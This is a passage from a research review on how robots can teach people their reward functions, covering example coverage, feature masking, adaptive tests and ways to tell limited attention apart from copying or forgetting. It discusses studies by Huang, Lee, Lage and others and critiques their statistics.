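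The pattern is still hard to explain if the viewer only infers weights. An exact learner can use an honest example to rule out wrong weights but never the right ones, so seeing one merge ahead should not make a merge behind harder to predict.

One-sided lessons do not necessarily lower a person's total score. The second row of the table shows a gain on one test and a loss on the other. The study weighted both behaviors equally, but a real car might merge ahead nine times out of ten. People who had seen only merges ahead would then usually predict correctly, though a wrong prediction might be dangerous in the rare exception.

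### Adding coverage to the observer model

Coverage was not a new concern for this group. An earlier workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, had already argued that good teaching needs coverage as well as a model of inexact inference. In the 2017 study, they put the two together and chose examples to maximize

P(w* | examples) + ν × (number of behaviors shown at least once)

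The first term is the original teaching objective. The second rewards the teacher for each of the eight behaviors in the lesson, but only when ν is 1. The value of ν is 0 as long as another example would increase the probability of the true weights by at least a small amount ε, and it becomes 1 once no example would.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three examples have raised the probability of the true weights to 60%, and no fourth example would raise it much further. The algorithm would stop there if not for the coverage term, which adds a full point for an example of a behavior the viewer hasn't seen. No change in probability could add that much, so the algorithm chooses an unseen behavior next and uses the observer model only to decide which example of it to show. It continues until the viewer has seen all eight behaviors.

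Without the delay, ν would be 1 from the beginning. A new behavior would then outweigh any difference in probability, so the algorithm would start by showing one example of each behavior. Two of the eight behaviors involve no interaction with the other car, so examples of them would reveal little about the car's trade-offs.

The final experiment had four groups. The researchers reused the scores of two groups from the earlier experiments, one that saw the best model's original examples and one that saw the random ones. They recruited 63 new people for the other two groups, of whom 53 passed the attention check. One of these new groups saw the best model's examples with coverage added, and the other saw one randomly chosen environment for each of the eight behaviors.

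| Lesson | Compared with random examples |
| --- | --- |
| Best model, no coverage | p = 0.23 |
| Random choice within each behavior | p = 0.159 |
| Best model with coverage | p = 0.049 |

People taught using the best observer model with coverage scored highest of the four groups, and only they scored significantly higher than the group given the random lesson. Huang and colleagues conclude that people benefit from combining a good observer model with coverage. They acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses, and a p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after such a correction. They also report no direct comparison between this lesson and the other two non-random lessons, so the table doesn't show that it was better than them. They did not randomly assign people across all four groups, because two groups came from earlier rounds of recruitment.

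A joint analysis of all four groups should give the best estimate of what coverage adds, but the published result contains an error. Huang and colleagues report F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F value corresponds to p = 0.18. Huang's 2019 dissertation repeats both numbers in a chapter that draws on the conference paper and its 2019 journal version. The 1.82 may be a mislabeled t value, which would give p = 0.07. The evidence for coverage is suggestive if so and weak if the F value is correct, but the overall effect is not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either case.

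### Features that the coverage term leaves out

The coverage term counts behaviors, so this experiment tested strategy coverage, not feature coverage. A lesson could include all eight behaviors and still fail to limit the weight on acceleration from both sides, the way G and H limited c. The tests also measured how well people recognized the car's paths, not what they had learned about any one feature.

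Huang's dissertation tests simulated viewers that each ignore one feature, either acceleration or turning. These viewers could not learn all five weights, so Huang counted a lesson as successful if they learned the other four in the right proportions. Lessons designed for viewers who attend to every feature worked much less well for these viewers, and almost none worked for an exact learner.

The car's behavior often made no sense to viewers who ignored a reward feature. In half of the environments chosen as examples, the best path changed when Huang removed the ignored feature from the reward. Removing acceleration would have led the car to a different behavior altogether in 21% of them, and removing turning would have done so in 14%. Showing every behavior does not solve this problem, because a viewer can see the car merge behind another car and still attribute the merge to the wrong feature.

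Viewers who considered too many features had no such difficulty. When Huang removed acceleration or turning from the car's reward, simulated viewers who still considered all five features learned as well as before. This was partly because Huang accepted any belief about the extra feature, so a viewer who wrongly believed that turning affected the car's reward would have counted as a success.

When simulated viewers ignored acceleration, the all-or-nothing model with physical distance produced the most effective lessons, as it had with real people. Huang infers from this that participants may have overlooked acceleration, which is harder to notice in a video than in a moving car. This result is the study's closest thing to evidence of limited attention, but it is indirect, because the experiment did not measure which features people noticed and the same model could have done best for other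 reasons.

### Why both behaviors might be necessary

In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues say their original models probably do not fully capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behavior. The 2017 paper gives three possible reasons. People may learn directly what the car does in each situation, without inferring a reward. They may infer a reward, but from a richer set of features than the car uses. Or they may predict in two stages, first which behavior the car will choose and then the most likely path of that kind.

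The dissertation tests a version of the first explanation, in which people predict by recalling similar examples, as in the generalized context model. In this model, a viewer facing a new merge recalls only earlier merges. A path gets a positive score if it follows a behavior the viewer saw in one of them, and zero otherwise. Huang then combined this memory model with the original observer models by taking the smaller of the two predictions, so a path seems likely only if it fits both what the viewer has inferred about the reward and what they have seen before.

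| Model | Correlation with people's confidence ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Inferring the reward | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Recalling examples | 0.40 |
| Both combined | 0.40 to 0.61 |

The combined model explains why showing a viewer examples of only one behavior can be worse than showing none. If a viewer has seen only merges ahead, every merge behind gets a score of zero from memory. If they have seen no merges, every path gets the same score from memory.

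However, Huang designed the model with this pattern in mind and tested it on the same participants' ratings. The model's memory component also depends on hand-drawn boundaries between behaviors. Even the highest correlation, 0.61, accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the ratings. The result makes it plausible that people use memory as well as inference, but it does not rule out the other two explanations. A viewer who predicts in two stages would also need to see both behaviors, and Huang did not test a two-stage model.

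### How people choose examples for others

People also seem to aim for coverage when they teach. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to imagine teaching trainees to recognize three species of aliens. The members of each species formed a series that changed gradually from one creature into another. Participants could choose one, two or three of these members as teaching examples.

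When they could choose only one example, they most often picked the creature in the middle (26% of the time), followed by the creatures at the two ends (12.5% each). On average, though, their choices were no closer to the middle than random picks would have been. With two examples, they most often chose both ends, and with three, both ends and the middle.

The researchers compared these choices with four rules, using image-recognition networks to measure how similar the creatures looked. One rule picks the most typical creatures, and another picks creatures that differ as much as possible from one another. A third picks the set that best represents the whole series, by maximizing

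sum over all creatures i of the similarity between i and the chosen example most like it

The fourth adds the second and third together. The table gives each rule's average error in predicting how typical and how varied people's choices were, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the network that matched people better:

| Rule | Error with two examples | Error with three examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most typical | 0.425 | 0.517 |
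| Most varied | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Most representative | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Representative and varied | 0.063 | 0.040 |

With two examples, people clearly seemed to balance representing the series against showing its extremes. The evidence for this balance is weaker with three examples, because the last three rules were about equally accurate. The rule of choosing only typical examples described people's choices poorly in both cases.

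The examples were pictures of creatures that varied in only one dimension, and the participants were not explaining a robot's reward. Qiu and colleagues also did not show the chosen examples to learners, so the study shows what people consider a good lesson but not whether learners learn from it. It does suggest another possible reason for the highway results. If viewers expect a teacher to show the full range, they may conclude from a lesson with only merges ahead that the car never merges behind.

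The formula for representativeness could also replace hand-drawn strategies with a graded measure of how similar two drives are. But a teacher would have to choose the set of drives carefully. If the similarity were 1 when the car behaved the same way in both drives and 0 otherwise, the sum would count the environments whose behavior appeared in the lesson. On the simulated highway, the first two examples would then be an empty merge and an undisturbed drive forward, because those are the most common behaviors. The viewer would learn little from either about how the car treats other drivers.

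## Showing one feature at a time and pointing features out

A lesson that covers every feature may still be too hard for a viewer who can follow only one or two at a time. A teacher can start with examples that involve few features and add the rest later. The teacher can also tell viewers what to look at.

### How feature masking works

Lee and colleagues tried the gradual approach in their 2022 study. Their algorithm masks a feature by holding back every example that would reveal something about its weight:

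1. List all the examples the robot could show, and write down the inequalities that each one implies under standard inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Count how many inequalities each feature enters. For instance, 2w_mud − 5w_step ≥ 0 counts toward mud and steps but not recharging.
3. Mask the feature with the lowest count by removing every example with an inequality that involves it.
4. From the remaining examples, pick the one that would rule out the largest share of the weights the viewer might still believe. Repeat until no example would rule out any more.
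5. Release the examples held back in step 3, mask the feature with the next lowest count, and repeat step 4. Continue until each feature has had a turn.
6. Release everything and repeat step 4 once more.

Features that appear in many inequalities are good references for measuring the others, so the algorithm masks them last. Steps are the obvious reference for the delivery robot because every action counts as one step.

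Of the constructed examples A to F, masking recharging leaves A and B, where the two routes differ only in mud and steps. Masking mud leaves C and D. E and F come last because their routes differ in all three features. They are still useful then because, if the weights can take any value, A to D show only that the mud penalty m and the recharge value r both lie between 2 and 4 steps, and E and F rule out half of the remaining combinations.

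The teacher must leave at least two features unmasked. If it masked both recharging and steps, the only examples left would be those in which the two routes differ only in mud. The robot would take the cleaner route whether a mud patch was as bad as one step or fifty, so viewers would learn that mud is bad but not how bad it is.

With more than three features, the algorithm starts with pairs, then moves to groups of three, and so on. Lee (2024) notes in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* that the work grows exponentially with the number of features. Three features require four rounds of selection, five require 26, and ten require 1,013. A teacher with many features could save effort by pairing each one only with the yardstick, as in feature coverage.

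Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the examples come in, as long as the viewer's attention set stays the same. Masking can therefore help only if early examples change how people take in later ones. For example, someone who already knows what mud is worth may have attention to spare for the charging station. But early examples could also make later ones harder to learn from. In the category-learning experiments, people stopped looking at features they didn't need, and a viewer who sees several maps on which stations make no difference may stop looking at stations.

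### The 2022 experiment

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online, assigned 54 to each of four groups, and analyzed 212 after removing four with unusually low scores. Two groups saw masked lessons and two did not. Within each pair, one group saw examples chosen with standard one-action comparison paths, and the other saw examples chosen to differ from the route the viewer probably expected.

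Everyone learned three tasks with three features each: the delivery and skateboard tasks from the 2021 experiments, and a new one with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties. Participants saw seven examples in the skateboard task and five in each of the others, and could rewatch them. In theory, all four lessons narrowed the possible weights by the same amount. Participants then predicted the robot's path on six new maps per task. The researchers again rated a map as harder if fewer weights would lead to the right path, this time counting only weights that a viewer might believe. These ratings predicted accuracy well. People got 86% of easy tests right, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

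| Examples chosen using | Masking | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-action comparison paths | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action comparison paths | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| The viewer's expected route | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| The viewer's expected route | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Scores averaged about 67% with masking and 65% without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect of masking between one point worse and five points better, so a large overall benefit is unlikely in tasks like these. Masking also had no significant effect on how informative or effortful people found the examples.

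The expected-route method lowered scores on easy tests and raised them on hard ones. Both differences were significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.048), but the overall difference was not (p = 0.49). People also rated these lessons as taking more effort, replayed the examples slightly more often, and took about half a second longer on each test. When Lee later analyzed the tasks separately, scores differed significantly only in the skateboard task, where the expected-route examples raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered them on easy tests from 77% to 59%.

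The table shows, though the averages do not, that the expected-route method lowered scores on easy tests only in the group without masking. The group that had both the method and masking scored 91%, as high as any other group. Examples that contradict what people expect may be easier to absorb when they involve fewer features.

This is the study's best evidence for masking, but the two lessons differed in more than masking. Without masking, the expected-route method would have needed fewer examples than the other methods, so the researchers made it choose less informative examples in two of the three tasks to keep the lessons equally long. People also rated the masked version as the most effortful of the four, although the researchers had predicted that it would be the least effortful.

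### Are three features too few?

Lee and colleagues suggest that masking one of the three features made little difference because three are already few enough to follow. This is plausible, since most students in the eye-tracking experiments looked at all three symbols at the start, and those who needed all three kept doing so. Participants in the robot study also had help, because the researchers told them the features and let them replay the examples.

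However, people got only 40% of the hard tests right, so they had plenty of room to improve. They may have struggled to work out trade-offs, and masking does not remove that difficulty, because even A and B require viewers to weigh mud against steps. The lessons were also short, with five examples spread over as many as four rounds, so people had little time to practice with any pair of features.

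An experiment with more features would help to settle whether the problem is narrow attention or trade-offs. Masking should help more with six features than with three if the problem is narrow attention, but about equally little in both cases if it is trade-offs. Lee expects larger benefits with more features but has not tested this.

### Testing viewers between examples

In 2024, Lee and colleagues instead used a teacher that checks what each viewer has learned and adapts the lesson. It still introduces features gradually (mud and steps, then recharging and steps, then all three), but it divides the lesson into short units. A unit might cover the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty.

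At the end of each unit, viewers predict the robot's path on new maps that look different from the examples and are more cluttered. If a prediction is wrong, the teacher shows the correct path, gives another, simpler example of the point the viewer missed, and tests them again. If they are still wrong, it keeps testing and correcting them until they get one right.

A wrong prediction also shows the teacher which comparison path the viewer has in mind. Without one, the teacher normally has to guess that path for the observer model. Suppose someone predicts a four-step detour around a mud patch that the robot would drive through. The difference between the two paths gives w_mud ≥ 4w_step, which is the limit this person had not learned. People can also learn from their prediction errors.

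The researchers recruited 206 people and analyzed data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group only watched examples. Another group also took a test after each unit and saw the correct answer after a wrong one. The third had the full system, with extra examples and repeated tests. To keep the amount of material similar, the researchers matched the groups on the median number of examples and tests, which was 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task.

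They measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the robot's real path.

| Lesson | Average regret |
| --- | --- |
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| Full system | 0.24 |

The full system cut regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

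The evidence is weaker than the 43% suggests. Lee reports that the groups did not differ significantly when answers were scored only as right or wrong, and that the researchers chose regret because it was a finer measure. They also ran the full-system group first, to decide how much material to give the others, instead of assigning people to all three groups at the same time. When participants guessed the weights at the end of each task, only 52% to 59% of each group got the signs right. The full system may therefore have helped people avoid high-regret mistakes without giving them a much better idea of the robot's weights.

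The experiment did not test whether the order of features helped, because the researchers did not vary the gradual curriculum. Only the tests, corrections and extra examples can explain the difference between the groups, and the study can't show how much each contributed. To measure the effect of order, the researchers would have to give some people the full system with masking and others the same system without masking.

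### Starting with clear cases

A teacher can also order examples by how close the decision is. In the standard theory of machine teaching, the best examples lie just on either side of a cut-off. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) shows that these are a bad choice when the learner doesn't know which feature matters.

The learner is an observer that can attend to only one feature at a time. Each item has d features with values from 0 to 1. Only the first feature matters, and the correct answer is "yes" if its value is above ½. The learner picks a feature and a cut-off at random from all the pairs that fit the examples so far, and keeps that pair until a new example contradicts it.

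Suppose the teacher shows a "yes" item whose first feature has the value a and a "no" item whose first feature has the value b. Any cut-off between b and a still fits, so the relevant feature has a range of a − b left. An irrelevant feature keeps a range too, equal to the difference between the two items on that feature. This averages ⅓ if the values are random. Call the total for all irrelevant features c. The learner's chance of answering a new item wrongly is then

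[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

If a and b are both very close to ½, the relevant feature has almost no range left. The learner will therefore almost certainly pick an irrelevant feature and do no better than a coin toss. Moving the two items apart leaves some poor cut-offs on the relevant feature, but makes the learner more likely to pick that feature in the first place. The error is lowest when

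a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2 and b = 1 − a

The table applies these formulas with the average value of c:

| Features | Best "yes" item | Best "no" item | Error after the best pair | Error after two close calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 44% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 49% | 50% |

Clear cases are the best examples only at the start. As examples are added, an irrelevant feature is unlikely to keep separating the "yes" items from the "no" items by chance, so c shrinks quickly and the best items move toward the cut-off. With ten features and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, the best "yes" items are at about 0.94 after two examples, 0.82 after four, 0.70 after six and 0.61 after eight.

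Khan and colleagues developed this theory to explain how people teach. They asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant lined up photographs of objects from least to most graspable, then showed some of them to the robot, labeling each object as graspable or not. The robot was not actually learning. Participants were told to use as few photographs as they felt necessary, but none started near their own cut-off between graspable and ungraspable objects. Twenty started with the most graspable object and six with the least. About half alternated between the two ends and worked inward, most of the others moved steadily from one end toward the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

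The theory predicts that people will start at the cut-off if there are no irrelevant features. In a later task with lines, reported in *Capacity, Learning, Teaching* (Zhu, 2013), 56% of 32 teachers did so, compared with none in the graspability task. This fits the prediction, although the two tasks may have differed in other ways. Neither study tested whether learners did better with clear cases. The line-sorting study by Patil and colleagues did test this, but its lines had no irrelevant features.

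For a robot, clear examples might be taking a two-step detour around five mud patches, then driving through one patch to save twenty steps. The theory supports starting with examples like these if viewers may think that walls, colors or the side of the map matter. It can't explain how to teach the trade-off between avoiding mud and saving steps, because a learner that can attend to only one feature can't represent that trade-off.

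Khan and colleagues' formula also relates clear cases to masking. They assume the teacher ignores the irrelevant features, so the two items differ in them at random. If a teacher could instead choose two items identical in every irrelevant feature, c would be zero and close calls would be best from the start. That is hard with photographs of toothbrushes and buildings, but easy on a grid. Clear cases should therefore matter most when the teacher can't keep other features constant.

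### Naming the feature

A robot could name a feature instead of arranging examples so that viewers notice it. Two studies from 2026 tested something similar, but with people teaching the robot.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. Participants knew all four goals: to keep the mug upright, low over the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Before they demonstrated the task, the robot either gave no guidance, showed how it would currently do it, or named the goal it was unsure about. Each participant tried all three versions.

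Naming a feature mostly made participants less careful about the other features. When the robot asked about distance to people, participants' distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance. Their average distance from people hardly changed, but distances varied more between participants because the request was ambiguous. Some demonstrated a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could.

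The robot learned a better reward only when it named the feature. The average gain was 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with small losses in the other two conditions. This gain depended on the robot assuming, when it interpreted the demonstrations, that people had concentrated on the named feature and been less careful about the others. Without that assumption, the gain became a loss of 0.017. When the researchers applied the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature may have helped mainly by giving the robot information about what people were attending to.

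In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to choose between pairs of simulated robot movements. In half the conditions, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about and asked people to focus on it. This significantly improved the reward it learned from ten answers (p < 0.001). People also found the questions easier, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Here too, the method interprets answers differently after naming a feature, so the improvement in the learned reward may not come entirely from better answers.

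In the same paper's simulations, when only one feature needed clarifying, naming it helped the robot at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. If people consider only the named feature, their answers contain no information about how to balance it against the others. One human participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

Both studies show that a single sentence can direct people's attention. They don't show that people learn a robot's objective better when the robot names a feature, because the participants already knew the objective and the robot was the learner. The robot-teaching studies by Lee and colleagues come closer to testing this, but every participant was told the features at the start, so the studies can't show what difference this made.

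A robot teacher should also expect that drawing attention to one feature will draw it away from others, as happened with the mug. In the constructed lesson, suppose a viewer who tracks mud and steps is about to watch E and F, and the robot says, "Watch the charging station." If the viewer starts tracking recharging too, the lesson works as intended. If they stop tracking either mud or steps to make room for it, no candidate fits both examples. It would probably be safer to name a trade-off, such as how many extra steps the robot will take to recharge, and to show examples in which nothing else differs.

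## Telling limited attention from other ways people learn

Pointing out a feature helps only viewers who were overlooking it, and a wrong prediction doesn't prove that a viewer overlooked it. Narayan looked for common misconceptions in the wrong answers from Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment. On one map, most people who answered wrong chose one of two routes through mud that the robot would have avoided. Narayan attributes both routes to a belief that a mud patch is less than twice as bad as a step. But someone who never noticed the mud, or who had forgotten an earlier example, could have chosen the same routes.

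The right response depends on the cause. Pointing at the mud won't help a person who saw it but misjudged how bad it is. A person who doesn't look at mud won't learn from a new example about it.

### Other explanations for a wrong answer

Some viewers may not infer a reward at all, but instead remember what the robot did and expect it to do the same in similar places. Researchers call this imitation learning. Copying works on maps that resemble the examples, unless they require a different route.

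Forgetting can look like inattention. A viewer who has watched five videos may have forgotten the first, and in Patil and colleagues' line-sorting study, people's results followed a model with limited memory. Someone who forgets should answer correctly right after an example but wrongly later, while someone who ignored the feature should do badly both times.

A viewer can also track a feature but miss small differences in it. Or they can treat two routes as the same because the routes run close together, as in the model by Huang and colleagues that compares paths by physical distance. Both errors should disappear as the differences grow.

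Other viewers may use a feature that the robot does not use, such as the side of the screen. Their errors should depend on that feature. If the teacher flips a map from left to right, the robot's best route flips with it, but a viewer who thinks the robot keeps to the left will now predict the other route.

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Someone may copy the robot's behavior but look only at the mud when deciding which example is most similar.

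### Copying in a medical task and on a grid

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared copying with reward inference in 147 people. About half watched a program treat simulated HIV patients. Six colored bars showed a patient's blood measurements, and the program gave the patient one of two drugs, both or neither. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. The other participants watched a program move around a grid of tiles in five colors, where each color had its own reward.

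Everyone saw one set of examples and then predicted the program's action in nine new situations. One algorithm chose examples for a learner who copies from similar cases. Another, based on Brown and Niekum's method, chose them for a learner who infers the reward. The researchers also gave the nine questions to simulated learners of both kinds. The table shows how often each answered correctly:

| Task | Examples chosen for | Simulated copier | Simulated reward inference | People |
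| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| Medical | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the medical task and 20% on the grid.

Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions. In the medical task, 78% described copying from similar cases, and only one person described something like reward inference. The examples chosen for copying worked significantly better (p < 0.001), as expected if participants were copying. However, those examples were 12 separate cases, while the others were four sequences of three consecutive cases. Participants given the separate cases therefore probably saw more variety, which might help any kind of learner.

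On the grid, 27% of participants described reward inference, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference (p = 0.24). The 20 people who described reward inference got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Those who described reward inference did about equally well with either set of examples, while the simulated learner's score fell from 100% to 22% with the wrong set. People who infer rewards apparently do it differently from the algorithm, perhaps because they expect a moving agent to be heading somewhere.

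The published answers also hint at limited attention. Of the 20 answers that the researchers classified as reward inference, 15 mention blue and no other color, and none names a color that the program avoided. A person who expects the shortest path to a blue tile is inferring a goal, but from only one of the five colors. However, short answers may leave out colors that people considered. In the medical task, one of the people who copied described comparing three of the six bars.

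Some participants used features the program did not have. One thought the program was trying to reach the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile color mattered. Telling people the reward features, as the robot-teaching studies usually do, evidently doesn't stop them from using others.

Lage and colleagues used only one set of examples of each kind and one set of nine questions per task, so the results may depend partly on those choices. They suggest that people copy more in unfamiliar settings. A delivery robot is probably closer to the grid than to the medical task, but people still did some copying in the grid task.

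### What people write during a lesson

Narayan asked some people for their reasons during the lesson. All 39 participants learned the delivery and skateboard tasks from the same examples and practice tests, and saw the correct route after each mistake. Thirteen had to explain their own predictions. Another 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained a better one. The remaining 14 gave no explanations.

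Two coders sorted the 363 explanations into types. They agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations that both of them coded, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.63). Narayan then classified each of the 25 people by their most frequent type of explanation:

| Most frequent type | People |
| --- | --- |
| Features, their costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| The task's instructions or goal | 4 |
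| How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 people who reasoned about features and costs generally predicted the robot's behavior best, both right after the lesson and a day or so later, though the one person in the "other" group sometimes did better. With only two copiers, the comparison between copying and reward inference is close to anecdotal. The result also doesn't show that reasoning about costs improves predictions, since people who understand the robot are better able to write about its costs.

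Explanations can also leave features out. One participant wrote that a trip to the recharging station would add too much distance to be worth it. The participant didn't mention mud but may have checked for it.

The later test, which thirty people took 24 to 36 hours after the lesson, provides some evidence about forgetting. The group that had explained nothing got slightly fewer answers right than before, and the other two groups got slightly more, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.59). The results show no sign of widespread forgetting overnight, though each group had only 8 to 12 people. People could also forget an early example before the lesson ends.

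### Making copying and inference disagree

Psychologists who study learning by observation design choices in which copying and goal inference lead to different answers, so they don't have to rely on explanations.

In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), people watched another player choose between slot machines. The other player knew which color of token was valuable, and the machines differed in how often they gave each color. One of the three machines was unavailable on each trial, and which one varied, so the other player's favorite machine could be a poor choice for the participant. In two groups of 30 people, choices reflected both the other player's past actions and the token that player seemed to want. People relied more on inferring the player's goal when this gave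 clear predictions.

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, turned this into a fishing game with a particularly clear test. A mentor who knows which fish is valuable chooses between boats, in this order:

1. The mentor picks a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only other boat has no chance.
2. The mentor picks a boat with an 80% chance over one with no chance.
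3. The mentor picks the 20% boat again, because the 80% boat is unavailable.

The participant then chooses between the 20% boat and the 80% boat without being told which fish is valuable. A participant who copies the mentor would pick the 20% boat, which the mentor chose most often and most recently, while one who infers the mentor's goal would pick the 80% boat. On average, the 226 participants made the choice that fitted goal inference 62% of the time. The model that best explained all their choices combined goal inference with repeating the mentor's last action. Raising the reward tenfold did not change the balance between the two.

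A robot teacher should not expect to sort viewers neatly into copiers and people who infer rewards, because one person may do both. But the teacher can still use the same method by adding a wall that makes a familiar route much worse.

### Test items for the delivery robot

Suppose a viewer has seen examples A to D. In A, the robot took a two-step detour around a mud patch, and in B it drove through a patch to save four steps. The true penalty for mud is three steps. These constructed test items have two routes each and no recharging station:

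1. The routes are equally long, but one crosses a mud patch.
2. A two-step detour avoids five mud patches.
3. A two-step detour avoids one patch, on a map that looks like B.
4. A four-step detour avoids one patch, on a map that looks like A.
5. Item 3 again, flipped from left to right.

Item 1 turns on mud alone, and the others turn on the trade-off between mud and steps. The clean route is on the left in items 1 to 4. The table shows which route each kind of viewer would predict:

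| Viewer | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understands the robot | Clean | Clean | Clean | Muddy | Clean |
| Ignores mud in the lesson and the test | Guesses | Muddy | Muddy | Muddy | Muddy |
| Ignored mud only in the lesson | Clean | Clean | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |
| Forgot what A and B showed about mud | Clean | Clean | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |
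| Overlooks single mud patches | Guesses | Clean | Muddy | Muddy | Muddy |
| Thinks a patch is only as bad as one step | Clean | Clean | Muddy | Muddy | Muddy |
| Copies the most similar example | Depends | Depends | Muddy | Clean | Muddy |
| Thinks the robot keeps to the left | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Muddy |

A total score is not enough, because a viewer who ignores mud completely gets item 4 right, while a copier gets it wrong. Item 2 separates a viewer who ignores mud from one who merely misses small amounts of it.

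Two rows are identical because a person who ignored mud during the lesson but notices it in the test knows no more about its penalty than a person who has forgotten A and B. To tell them apart, the teacher can ask a version of item 3 right after A and again at the end. The person who forgot will get it right the first time. Asking what happened in the videos is less useful, because Vance and colleagues found that people also have poor memory of things they barely looked at.

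The teacher would need similar items for recharging, and one that trades recharging off against mud. In that item, two routes could be equally long, with one crossing a mud patch and passing a station. The robot takes the muddy route because a recharge is worth 3.5 steps. An item for steps alone needs two clean routes of slightly different lengths. The items for different features should be about equally hard, or a difficult trade-off could look like an ignored feature. The difficulty rating from Lee and colleagues' 2022 study would help, since it tracked people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

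One item of each kind is not enough to rule out guessing. With four versions of item 1, a viewer who guesses still gets at least three right 31% of the time. With eight versions, a guesser gets at least seven right only 3.5% of the time, while an attentive viewer who slips on one item in ten gets at least seven right 81% of the time. Eight versions for each of three features makes 24 items before counting any trade-off items, compared with six test maps per task in Lee and colleagues' 2021 and 2022 studies. That is too many for an everyday lesson, but reasonable for a study that compares observer models.

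### Adding reasons and gaze

Test answers alone may still fit several explanations. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used a language model to search for the cognitive model that best explained how each of 72 people chose between gambles. When the researchers added what people had said aloud while choosing, the resulting models predicted new choices significantly better, and the best model was of a different type for 69% of people. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers don't report how often the type would change if they simply repeated the search.

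How far to trust the reasons people give for their choices depends on the question. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed in nine attributes. Participants then rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights that best explained a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research.

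People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported whether they had, for example, relied on a single attribute or treated several as equally important. Guessing would have been correct 17% of the time. Accuracy varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers found no trait that reliably predicted it.

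A robot teacher should therefore ask people which features mattered and rely less on their descriptions of their method. Asking for a rating of each feature also avoids the problem in Narayan's study, where it was unclear why an explanation left out a feature. The ratings should come after the test, because the list of features would remind people of any they had overlooked. Even then, people's ratings may be less accurate than in the study by Morris and colleagues, whose participants saw every attribute in a table and did not have to count steps.

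Thinking aloud gives an earlier record, and analyzing it no longer takes much work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people solving arithmetic puzzles and used software to transcribe the recordings and code their reasoning steps. Coding took less than two hours and $74; the researchers estimated that people would have needed 816 hours. Speaking aloud slowed participants by about seven seconds per puzzle, but the same puzzles remained hard. About a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant, so some viewers would need reminders to keep talking.

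Gaze is better evidence that someone ignored a feature than that they used it. A viewer who never looked near the charging station probably did not consider it, but *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of eye-tracking research, points out that people can look at something without taking it in. The review also cites evidence that people use up to 20% more of the available information when their choices have real consequences, so unpaid tests may overestimate how much people ignore.

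### Estimating attention from a person's own actions

Attention-aware inverse planning, the method that Banerjee and colleagues developed for drivers, works backward from a person's actions to what they had in mind. It builds on value-guided construal, but adds a bias for each kind of object. The probability that a driver keeps a set of objects C in mind is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + λ_ice × ice patches in C + λ_cone × cones in C + λ_car × parked cars in C)

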